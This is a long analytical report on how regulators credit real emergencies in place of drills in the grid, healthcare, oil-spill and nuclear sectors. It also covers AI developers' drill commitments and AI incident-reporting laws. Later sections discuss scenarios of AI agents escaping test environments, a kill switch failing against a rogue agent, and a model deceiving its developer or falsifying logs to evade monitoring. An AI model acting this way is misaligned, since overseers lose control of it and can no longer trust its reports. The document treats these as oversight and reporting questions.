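The examples in CMS's original memo of September 2020, *Guidance related to the Emergency Preparedness Testing Exercise Requirements* (2020), let a facility skip only one exercise. In one example, an inpatient facility held a tabletop exercise in January 2020, activated its emergency plan in March and had a full-scale exercise due in November. It could skip the November exercise but had to hold both kinds in 2021. Under the revised memo, the same facility could also skip the full-scale exercises in 2021 and 2022 if it was still operating under its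 activated plan, but it still had to hold its exercise of choice each January.

Exemptions did not accumulate. A hospital that faced a wildfire during the pandemic had two emergencies in one year but could skip only that year's exercise. LeadingAge's *CMS Reviews Emergency Preparedness and Actual Emergency Exemptions* (2022) gave nursing home operators a similar example with a tornado.

CMS was less clear about providers that returned to normal partway through a year. In one of its examples, a facility deactivated its emergency plan in March 2021 and still had to hold its full-scale exercise that November because it had not activated the plan again. Yet the memo also bases the exemption on "any activation" during the facility's 12-month cycle, and LeadingAge told nursing homes that the plan only had to be active during the cycle. By that reading, the facility in CMS's example could also have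 skipped the November exercise. The two answers are consistent if an activation must either begin within the cycle or still be under way when the exercise falls due, but a nursing-home manager would have had to infer that rule from the examples.

The exemption could leave long gaps between full-scale exercises even after a short emergency. In another of CMS's examples, an outpatient provider held a full-scale exercise in January 2020 and activated its plan two months later, so it could skip the full-scale exercise due in January 2022. If it kept to its alternating schedule, its next one would fall in January 2024, four years after the last. It would have held two exercises of choice in the meantime, but both could have been workshops.

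CMS had a good practical reason for the exemption, since a hospital with full wards can't easily spare nurses to treat mock patients. But that doesn't show the hospital would have done well in the exercise it skipped. By 2022 a nursing home might have spent two years isolating residents and covering for sick staff without ever practising how to carry bedridden residents down the stairs. Some of those who took part in its last evacuation exercise had probably left. CMS seems to have recognised the problem, because it encouraged exempt providers to hold exercises based on their local risks, but it didn't require them to.

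When a regulator excuses an organisation from a drill because of a real emergency, an assessor should ask whether the regulator accepted the emergency as evidence that the organisation can respond, or was only sparing it extra work while it was busy.

### Oil spills

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 led four US agencies (the Coast Guard, EPA, PHMSA and BSEE) to set up a joint exercise programme for companies that might spill oil, including the operators of tankers, pipelines and offshore platforms. Their *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines* set out the conditions for exercise credit. Version 2016.1 took effect in October 2018, and a company should check for a later edition before relying on its exact wording. Following the guidelines is voluntary, but it is one accepted way for a company to meet its legal duty to hold exercises.

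Under PREP, a company has to exercise every component of its response plan in each three-year cycle, through many small exercises rather than one big one. These include quarterly calls to the designated contact for spills (the "qualified individual"), yearly exercises for the incident-management team, and regular deployments of floating barriers and other equipment. At least one incident-management exercise per cycle must involve a worst-case spill.

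A real spill can replace any of these exercises if the response met that exercise's objectives, someone evaluated the response, and the company kept proper records. The company earns credit for each exercise separately, so a small leak at a dock might count as the quarterly call and the equipment deployment, but the management team would still have to rehearse a worst-case spill.

The objectives can be quite strict. For the quarterly call, staff must reach the qualified individual by voice, and an electronic message counts only if they can't. An employee who emailed when a voice call was possible would earn no credit for the call, even if they then cleaned up the spill perfectly. The exercise is meant to test whether staff can reach the person they need, and an email can sit unread all night.

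Companies can also claim credit for responding to a "significant" threat of a spill. If a tanker runs aground without leaking, its crew may still call the right people and its contractors may put barriers in the water. PREP can safely credit such a near miss because the response must meet the same objectives as an exercise. NERC has no such objectives, so it has more reason to exclude failed attacks.

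The company decides for itself which exercises a spill has replaced. It records what happened, which objectives it met, which parts of the plan it used and what it learned, and an authorised representative signs the document. The guidelines suggest finishing this within 60 days. The obvious weakness is that the company grades its own response and saves the cost of an exercise if it gives itself a pass.

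Unannounced exercises partly make up for this. Most companies must hold one for their own staff each year, and a real spill can count if the company evaluates it and documents that it met the objectives. Regulators can also run unannounced exercises. The Coast Guard may run up to four a year in each port zone, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may test up to 10% of the companies in a region each year. A company that passes usually won't face another regulator-run exercise for three years, while one that fails may have to repeat the exercise, revise its plan or face penalties.

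#### Credit for a whole area

Government agencies and industry also hold a joint exercise of each area's spill plan every four years. A real spill can replace this too, but the conditions are stricter:

- The responders used the area's plan.
- The appropriate organisations worked together under a unified command.
- The response met the objectives of an area exercise.
- Someone evaluated the response.
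- The record explains in detail how the response met each major objective.
- The record names the contractors and equipment involved, includes the initial action plan, and discusses the procedures that responders used.

For area exercises, the federal official in charge of the response makes a recommendation, and a committee from the four agencies, rather than the company, grants or refuses the credit. Only this credit explicitly requires that responders used the plan. A company's own credit depends on meeting the objectives, although some of those refer to its plan, such as contacting the qualified individual "as detailed in the plan".

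California gives companies less discretion. According to its Office of Spill Prevention and Response (OSPR), state drill coordinators evaluate exercises and decide on credit, and companies that miss mandatory objectives in certain exercises receive only partial credit. A spill that doesn't qualify as a replacement for an exercise can still satisfy a facility's separate duty to practise notifications if staff called the qualified individual and the spill-response contractor within 30 minutes of discovering the spill and kept a record.

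That clock starts when the company discovers the spill or, in an exercise, after the organisers have described the scenario, so neither kind of evidence would show that a company was slow to detect a spill.

### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the most developed method for assessing drills and real emergencies together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) monitors each plant through a set of performance indicators, including Drill/Exercise Performance. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) gives the rules for calculating it. The Institute is the industry's trade body, but it produced the guideline jointly with the NRC, according to the regulator's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

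The indicator covers three tasks: classifying the emergency, notifying state or local authorities, and recommending protective actions for the public, such as evacuation. Each occasion on which staff should perform one of these tasks is a scored opportunity. A "General Emergency" can produce four of them, because staff have to declare it, notify the authorities, develop a recommendation and pass the recommendation on. The formula is

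indicator = 100 × (opportunities met in the last eight quarters) / (all opportunities in the last eight quarters),

where both counts include drills, exercises and real emergencies.

To meet an opportunity, staff must be both timely and accurate. They should classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that conditions have crossed a defined threshold, and they must start notifying the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. They can't use the first 15 minutes to try to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency. To be accurate, they must choose the right class and correctly complete the notification form, which covers details such as the wind direction and whether the plant is releasing radiation.

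A plant that scores 90% or more is "green". Below 90% it is "white", which can bring extra attention from the regulator, and below 70% it is "yellow". Other indicators have a red band for unacceptable performance, but this one doesn't. In the guideline's worked example, a plant has met 75 of 84 opportunities, or 89.3%, so it is white. With 76, it would have scored 90.5% and been green.

#### Why a plant can't leave out its failures

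The plant must count at least its real emergency declarations and its formally evaluated exercises. It may add other drills only if it said in advance that it would score them, and it cannot remove an opportunity because staff did badly. These rules solve much of the problem of a developer showing an assessor only its one good response out of five.

Several smaller rules prevent other ways of improving the score. If someone running a drill prompts a participant towards the right answer, the opportunity counts as a failure. If staff declare an emergency when conditions have not crossed any threshold, the classification counts as a failure, but assessors judge the telephone call that follows separately. A wrong classification counts only once, even if it affects everything the staff do afterwards.

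The guideline also covers some emergencies that staff missed. A plant may discover that conditions crossed an emergency threshold and returned to normal without anyone declaring an emergency. If the instruments had shown the problem and the operators failed to recognise it, the plant must record a failed classification. If the operators had no indication available, for example because the plant lacked the right sensor, the event doesn't count. The indicator still covers detection better than an incident log that starts only when somebody notices the incident.

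When drills and emergencies are combined in one score, a real failure can have little effect on it. Suppose a plant has met all 80 of its opportunities in drills, then classifies a real emergency late and reports it late. Its score is 80 out of 82, or 97.6%, which is still well within the green range. The NRC compensates for this by also inspecting the response to every actual event. Anyone who borrows the formula without the inspections could miss a badly handled emergency.

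A real emergency also doesn't excuse the plant from an exercise under this indicator, but it can count as practice for the people involved. A second indicator measures the percentage of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters, with a green threshold of 80%. If staff earn this credit by classifying an emergency or notifying the authorities, the plant must include their results, including any mistakes, in its performance score.

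#### Emergencies that turn out not to be emergencies

A nuclear plant sometimes declares an emergency and later concludes that conditions never justified one. It can then retract the notification it sent to the NRC. The industry and the NRC had to decide whether the response still counted.

They agreed in January 2020 that it did, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *FAQ 21-02, R0* (2021). The FAQ proposed new wording for the guideline, to take effect on approval. Under this wording, the plant must count the opportunities from a retracted emergency, and assessors must judge them on the information available to the decision-maker at the time. What staff learned later may justify the retraction but "has no relevance" to the score.

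This rule can help or hurt a plant. If a faulty sensor shows that conditions have crossed a threshold, an operator who declares an emergency within 15 minutes earns a success, even though the reactor was never in danger. If the plant then takes 40 minutes to call the state, that counts as a failure, even if the plant later retracts the notification. The Institute describes real declarations as "a true test" of the plant's ability to classify and notify, and a false alarm tests those abilities about as well as a real emergency. Without the rule, staff who expected hindsight to count against them might wait too long to declare an emergency when the evidence is unclear.

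#### Changes to nuclear oversight

The NRC's guidance page lists revision 7 of the guideline, from 2013, as the one to use. After an executive order in May 2025, however, NRC staff began a comprehensive review of the wider oversight system, starting with the performance indicators. The assessment manual issued in May (NRC, 2026) still has a section on indicators, but revised inspection procedures effective from July (NRC, 2026) replaced a different emergency-preparedness indicator, the one for public warning systems. The 90% and 70% thresholds may no longer hold, so they need checking before being applied to a plant today.

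### What the four regimes share and what they depend on

The table sets the main rules side by side. For oil spills it covers only the credit that a company can claim for itself.

| | Electric grid | Hospitals and nursing homes | Oil spills | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that qualifies | An attack that compromises or disrupts a covered system | An emergency that requires the provider to activate its plan | A spill or a significant threat of one | A declared emergency, even if the plant later retracts it |
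| Drill it replaces | The test due every 15 months | The next full-scale or functional exercise | Any exercise whose objectives the response met | None |
| Records | Deviations from the plan, and lessons within 90 days | Proof of activation and an analysis of the response | Objectives met, parts of the plan used, and lessons | Opportunities met and missed, every quarter |
| Who decides | The company, subject to audit | The provider, subject to inspection | The company, subject to checks by the agencies | The plant calculates the score and the regulator inspects |
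| What still needs a drill | Nothing until the next test | The exercise of choice | Parts of the plan that the response did not use | All scheduled exercises |

In every regime, the organisation needs a plan before the emergency and a written record afterwards to receive credit. Credit also expires. A power company has to test again within 15 months, and a nuclear plant's results stop counting after two years. Expiry is a reasonable protection against staff turnover and new technology, although a fixed period can be too long for an organisation that changes quickly.

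The regimes differ most in how much the quality of the response matters. A power company or hospital can earn credit for a bad response, but an oil company that applies the rules honestly earns credit only if its response met the objectives. If the response missed them, the company holds the exercise instead, and its exercise record may end up containing only passes. Only the nuclear indicator requires the organisation to keep the failure in the same record as its successes.

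The nuclear approach works because the plans are mature enough for people to agree on the right answer. Engineers have worked out in advance which readings correspond to which class of emergency, so an assessor can say that staff should have made a particular declaration by 3:15. Even in this industry, scoring becomes optional where plans are less detailed. Plants prepare detailed protective actions for the ten miles around a reactor, but if an exercise calls for a recommendation beyond that distance, the plant may decide beforehand not to score it because of its "ad hoc nature". NERC's record of deviations also relies on a detailed plan, since staff can hardly deviate from a plan that merely tells them to respond appropriately.

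Standard scenarios matter most in deciding which exercises a real event can replace. Oil spills vary in size and place, but responders usually make the same calls and deploy similar equipment, so PREP can list objectives in advance and compare a real spill with them. Medicare providers face fires, storms, power cuts and pandemics, which require different skills. CMS still lets any of these replace the next full-scale exercise, so a provider's exemption is weak evidence of how it would handle the others.

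A percentage score also needs many opportunities. The plant in the guideline's example had 84 in two years. Young (2023), in *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics*, drafted simpler indicators for new types of reactor, partly because their operators would have less data. These would count the times staff failed to meet an objective in the last eight quarters. One failure or none would be green, and two or more would be yellow. After a yellow result, the operator would have to run another drill or exercise, usually within 90 days, to show that it had fixed the problem.

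Young's draft also has a significant weakness, which is that operators could choose whether to count real emergencies. If they could choose after seeing how an emergency went, they could leave out the ones that went badly. The draft was the industry's own proposal, and the Institute didn't plan to seek the regulator's endorsement. But the draft's approach of counting failed objectives and then requiring proof of a fix would suit any organisation that has only a few opportunities a year.

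All four regimes leave much of the first judgment to the organisation, which is tolerable only because somebody else can check it. State inspectors can ask a hospital for its staff alerts, and the Coast Guard can turn up at an oil terminal without warning. Nuclear plants get the closest attention, with two resident NRC inspectors at each operating site.

The NRC is now reducing some of that oversight. In its announcement, it estimates that its 2026 changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that three emergency-preparedness inspections, including the one that covers how plants evaluate their drills, will happen every two years instead of every year. The NRC justifies the changes by citing the industry's strong performance, which it can support with indicator data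 that plants have reported since 2000. Such light checking would be much harder to justify in an industry without that history, such as frontier AI.

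## What AI developers have promised and disclosed about drills

US nuclear plants report every quarter how their staff performed in scored drills and emergencies. There is much less public evidence about AI developers' drills. OpenAI promised yearly drills in 2023 and dropped the promise in 2025. In October 2026 it gave a two-sentence statement about its exercises. An assessor who receives an incident record instead of a drill report may have little to compare it with.

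### OpenAI's promise of yearly drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, was the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks. Under this policy, a new Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would "call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and a separate Preparedness team would manage the drills.

OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory", settle its default responses to foreseeable emergencies, and test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". A drill that includes the right executives could reveal, for example, that an engineer who knows how to take a model offline would hesitate to do it on the morning of a product launch.

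OpenAI could have satisfied its policy with one tabletop exercise a year and no outside observer. The framework only recommended the yearly minimum, and OpenAI's leadership had the final say on the group's proposals unless the board overruled it. The framework did not specify scenarios or require OpenAI to publish results. Independent auditors would check the company's model evaluations but had no role in the drills.

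OpenAI ended the document with two worked examples. In one, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion. In the other, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months and ask for a fast-track decision. Both show how the company would decide when it has time to deliberate, and neither involves an emergency that has already begun. The company would have much less time if an agent were running out of control on someone else's servers.

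OpenAI dropped the requirement for yearly drills in the next version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes, explaining that the company was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. OpenAI may have continued to hold drills, but the 2025 text doesn't require them. The text keeps a fast-track process for sudden severe risks and calls for security staff to be on call around the clock for models that reach its "High" capability threshold.

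### Whether red-teaming can replace a drill

OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because developers change their models and safeguards often. The result of a yearly drill can soon be out of date, while continuous testing might catch a filter that stopped working last week.

Some of OpenAI's suggested tests also involve people. Red-teamers could pretend to be a misbehaving agent and see whether the monitors catch them. The company could measure how quickly its human monitoring teams detect and act on misuse or fix a known jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). It could also study whether reviewers understand a warning and act on it before serious harm occurs. The red-team test would be close to an unannounced drill for detection if nobody warned the monitoring staff. However, OpenAI offers all of these tests as illustrations and cautions readers not to treat them as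 a checklist, so the framework isn't evidence that anyone has carried them out.

Even if OpenAI ran all of these tests, they would mostly cover detecting and classifying incidents and, to some extent, containing them. They wouldn't show whether the on-call engineer can reach an executive who is willing to withdraw a model, whether anyone knows whom to call at a company that an agent has broken into, or whether staff can restore the service without destroying evidence. Nor would they do much to test whether staff would shut down a profitable product despite the business pressures that OpenAI worried about in 2023.

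### What OpenAI has published since 2025

Several newer OpenAI documents deal with emergencies, and an assessor should check them for a drill requirement before treating the 2025 text as the company's current position. *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a section on critical safety incidents, with headings for detection and triage; investigation, mitigation and response; and external reporting. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has a section on incident response and disclosure.

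In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI could use the rewrite to restore the drills.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. OpenAI wants this documentation eventually to become a "safety case", the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this aim aspirational. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

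A safety case could make drills more important. If OpenAI argued that a training run was safe partly because staff would stop it at the first sign of trouble, a reviewer could reasonably ask when staff had last practised stopping a run and how long it took.

It is also unclear who would run the drills now. OpenAI originally gave the job to its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An assessor doesn't need to settle the dispute and would only have to ask who ran the last drill and who is responsible for the next one.

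### Anthropic and other developers

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a promise to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios". The promise was firmer than OpenAI's recommended minimum in one respect, since Anthropic committed to holding the exercises. But it gave no frequency, so an outsider could not have told when an exercise was overdue.

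Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy, so a commitment in the old version may no longer bind the company. An assessor would need to check whether it appears in the current text. If it doesn't, the assessor could ask whether Anthropic stopped the exercises or only stopped promising them. If it does, the assessor could ask for the date of the latest exercise.

Published comparisons of company policies reveal little about drill commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, on nine elements, such as the security of model weights, the timing of evaluations and accountability. Neither drills nor incident response is among the nine. This is consistent with drill promises being uncommon, but it doesn't show that there are none, because a list of common elements would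 leave out something that only one or two companies had promised. An assessor has to read each company's current policy to find out what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has committed to.

In a passage that METR quotes, xAI says its policy sets out procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. A drill listed under that wording would be optional.

The comparison is more useful for finding promises that a company ought to rehearse. As of December 2025, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment plans and eight with conditions for halting development. Halting development requires several people to act. Someone must notice that the conditions apply and persuade senior managers to accept the cost, and then engineers have to stop the work without losing the records they need. A company can rehearse all these steps without waiting for an emergency. An assessor could therefore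 ask any of these developers whether it has practised a halt, even if its policy never mentions drills.

### OpenAI's statement and Anthropic's silence

Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the article. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

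OpenAI's statement is some evidence that the company still holds exercises, 18 months after it gave them a lower priority. The phrase "discuss and work through" suggests tabletop exercises rather than exercises on working systems, although a spokesperson's wording isn't conclusive. The statement gives no dates, scenarios, participants or results, so an assessor couldn't identify any scored opportunities from it or tell whether OpenAI's on-call engineers took part.

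Anthropic's refusal to comment is not evidence either way. Companies turn down reporters for many reasons, and Anthropic had legal reasons to be careful. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that it had issued a prospectus for a public share sale. A refusal to answer an auditor or a regulator would deserve much more weight.

NDTV, Tom's Hardware and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* all retold the Axios report, so the four articles amount to only one confirmation of OpenAI's exercises.

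The retellings also changed some details. The original describes an attack on South Korean financial organisations by a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal bank customers' data, while Digital Trends describes "rogue AI agents" attacking two banks. Misuse by a human attacker and a rogue agent require different responses, so an assessor who took scenarios from press coverage could test the wrong one.

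### Preparing for the political aftermath

Axios reports that company executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. Much of the planning it describes is preparation for the public and political revolt that might follow, rather than a rehearsal of incident response. Axios says the work includes testing worst-case scenarios but consists mainly of "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives reportedly believe that regulation can't pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

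This has some value in an emergency. Officials will want facts within hours, and a company that has already decided who speaks to them can let its engineers keep working. Such planning may also teach executives which decisions they would face.

An exercise whose scenario begins after a disaster doesn't test the detection and containment that might have prevented it. For example, if a developer's policy staff spend an afternoon on a scenario in which an agent has already shut down a regional power grid, they might learn how to brief a senator and what to tell the press, but not whether the monitoring team would have noticed the agent or whether anyone could have cut off its access in time. A company could record both this exercise and a full technical rehearsal as a "preparedness exercise", which is a good reason to ask who took part and what they did.

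Shutdown controls show the difference between political and technical exercises. Axios reports that politicians from both parties and some in the industry support requiring a kill switch on advanced AI, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Executives in a political exercise might debate whether to support such a law, while engineers in a technical one would operate the switch on a replica and check that the agent had stopped. Tom's Hardware mentions, without giving details, a case in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent and the startup had to pause its testing. It is much better to discover a failure like that in a drill.

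Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. If they are right, a developer that drills once a year would hold at most one more drill before the event, though people close to a technology can overestimate how fast things will happen.

### The June 2024 exercise with the US government

CISA's AI tabletop exercise of June 2024 is better documented than the developers' own exercises, mainly because the agency issued a press release about it. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. If they shared the time equally, each had less than five minutes to speak, too little to describe their organisation's response in detail.

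CISA named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Scale AI among the participants, along with security companies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the defence and justice departments. The list does not name Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, but it ends with "other leading technology firms", so any of them may have taken part.

The CISA tabletop exercise had a fairly narrow scope. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024), the organisers designed it around incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it. That would include the theft of a model's weights, but severe misuse by a paying customer fits less well.

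The published results are mostly general. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations when an AI incident happens. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks said the exercise helped identify possible new threats. OpenAI's head of security praised the collaboration in the press release. Neither the release nor the Axios article lists any action that participants missed or handled badly.

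Finding the right contacts is a modest but useful result. A developer that discovers its agent on a power company's network at 2 a.m. needs a telephone number more than a policy. But contact details go out of date quickly, which is why US oil companies have to practise reaching their spill contact every quarter. A developer that relies on the 2024 exercise should be able to show that someone has tried the numbers since.

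CISA planned to use lessons from the exercise in a playbook on how government and industry should work together in an AI security incident. It also announced a second exercise for later in 2024, which would include companies that build AI into critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. An AI company that cites a joint exercise should be able to say how it changed its own procedures afterwards.

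### Emergencies without a described drill

OpenAI's statement, the Axios report and the accounts of the 2024 tabletop exercise do not cover most of the serious emergencies. The table lists what they contain and what a useful drill would add.

| Emergency | What the public accounts contain | What staff would need to rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Nothing specific | Deciding whom to warn and what else to protect when nobody can recall the copy |
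| A customer uses a model for a serious attack | Axios mentions misuse as something that could set off a political backlash | Finding the accounts, and deciding whether to restrict innocent customers as well |
| The developer's own agents break out of a test environment | Axios mentions this too, again as a cause of backlash | Cutting off the agents' access, saving the logs and calling anyone affected |
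| The developer has to withdraw its main model | Nothing specific | Reaching an executive with the authority to do it, then carrying it out |
| Attackers compromise an AI-enabled system | The 2024 tabletop, with the scenario withheld | Containing the attack on real or replica systems |

These accounts have gaps, but developers may well have rehearsed every emergency in the table. They have reasonable grounds for keeping the details private. A report that only two people can revoke an agent's access, and that one of them took three hours to answer the phone, would help an attacker as much as an auditor. Drill results could also appear elsewhere, such as in the system cards and risk reports that developers publish about their models, so an assessor should search those too.

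A developer that keeps its drill report from the public can still show it to the assessor in confidence, including the date, the scenario, the people who took part and the actions they missed. It can also let the assessor speak to someone who was on call that day. If the developer only says that drills took place, the assessor can't give it credit for any particular part of the response.

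## How AI incidents are reported and what the reports contain

A developer can keep its drills private, but it may have a legal duty to report an incident. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents, during a test of its hacking skills, broke into a software company's servers and copied customer records. Nobody was injured. The developer might tell a regulator, warn other AI companies, publish its own account or say nothing, and a journalist might write about the breach anyway. An assessor could learn of the breach from any of these reports, but few of them would show how well the developer responded.

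Two of the three main reporting laws are in force as of December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has already opened the portal where developers will register and file reports, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

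### Reports to California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. New York amended its law to match in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both states now define a reportable "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

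- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

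A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

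Under these definitions, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was harmed, the developer would have nothing to report. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft of weights if it causes property loss, but the reporting duty does not. A developer that has never filed a report may therefore have had several serious incidents.

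The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules, which combine the AI Act with a voluntary code of practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
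| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate notice |
| Required contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same | The timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective actions and root cause |
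| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | Authorities must protect confidential information |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as New York's 72 hours. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

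Suppose a model that has escaped its developer's control injures someone on 1 March. Staff see strong evidence of this on 20 March and finish investigating on 25 March. New York's reporting deadline would be 23 March. California's would be 4 April if "discovering" means seeing the evidence, or 9 April if it means confirming the incident. New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

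A developer that takes six months to notice an incident can still meet either deadline. The only date a report must include is that of the incident. A regulator could count the days from then until the filing, but that total would combine the time taken to notice the incident with the time taken to report it. If a California report were filed on 9 April, 39 days after the injury, the regulator couldn't tell from it whether the developer took five weeks to notice the injury or noticed immediately and delayed reporting it.

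Infobae reports that in New York the 24-hour notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report, so a developer's on-call team may have to call the police one day and file with the state two days later. In either state, a developer that later learns something new about the incident "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, so the regulator may hear nothing more.

#### Duties to respond

Both laws also cover the response itself, though less directly. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but neither law requires drills. New York's law requires the framework to cover this "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. If a framework promised that staff would cut off a runaway agent within an hour and they took three days, the state could seek a penalty. But each developer writes its own framework,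 and a vague one is hard to violate.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them in either state.

### Reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

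- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The thresholds are much lower than California's. A single serious injury can meet them, as can serious property damage far below $1 billion.

The Act leaves the details to the code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe their response and analyse the root cause, so the final report is fairly close to an after-action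 review.

To find incidents they might have missed, signatories also agree to follow the media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. An assessor could use the records of this work to see how a signatory found out about each incident.

However, a developer can comply with the Act without signing the code. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't have to meet the code's deadlines or include everything the code requires in a report.

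### Where the laws separate an incident from a test

Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a reporting law has to avoid treating every instance of it as an emergency. If developers had to report each time a model behaved deceptively in an evaluation, they might run fewer evaluations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with this by excluding deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

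The exclusion applies only to deception. If a model escaped its developer's control during an evaluation and then injured someone, the developer would still have to report it, whatever the evaluation was for.

The exclusion also depends on what the test was designed to elicit. The agent that broke into the software company was in a hacking test, which isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. If the agent had falsified its activity logs to get past the developer's monitors, the plain wording suggests the exclusion wouldn't apply. The developer might reply that any realistic hacking test encourages a model to hide its actions. An assessor could check this by asking for the test plan written beforehand.

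#### Whether the breach would be reportable

In California and New York, the developer in the example probably wouldn't have to report the breach. Nobody was injured, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply, which leaves only the clauses on catastrophic risk and deception.

The agent's conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since it carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. A regulator could argue that the same kind of attack might have caused a catastrophe, and that the smaller harm came from that risk materialising. This argument seems weak, because a risk of killing 50 people has hardly "materialised" if nobody was hurt.

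Only the deception clause could cover a near miss, because it doesn't require any harm. The developer would have to report the breach if the agent got around the developer's controls by deceiving it, and thereby demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking through a security control isn't necessarily deception, and deceiving the software company wouldn't count because the clause covers only deception of the developer. The developer is also the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk hasn't.

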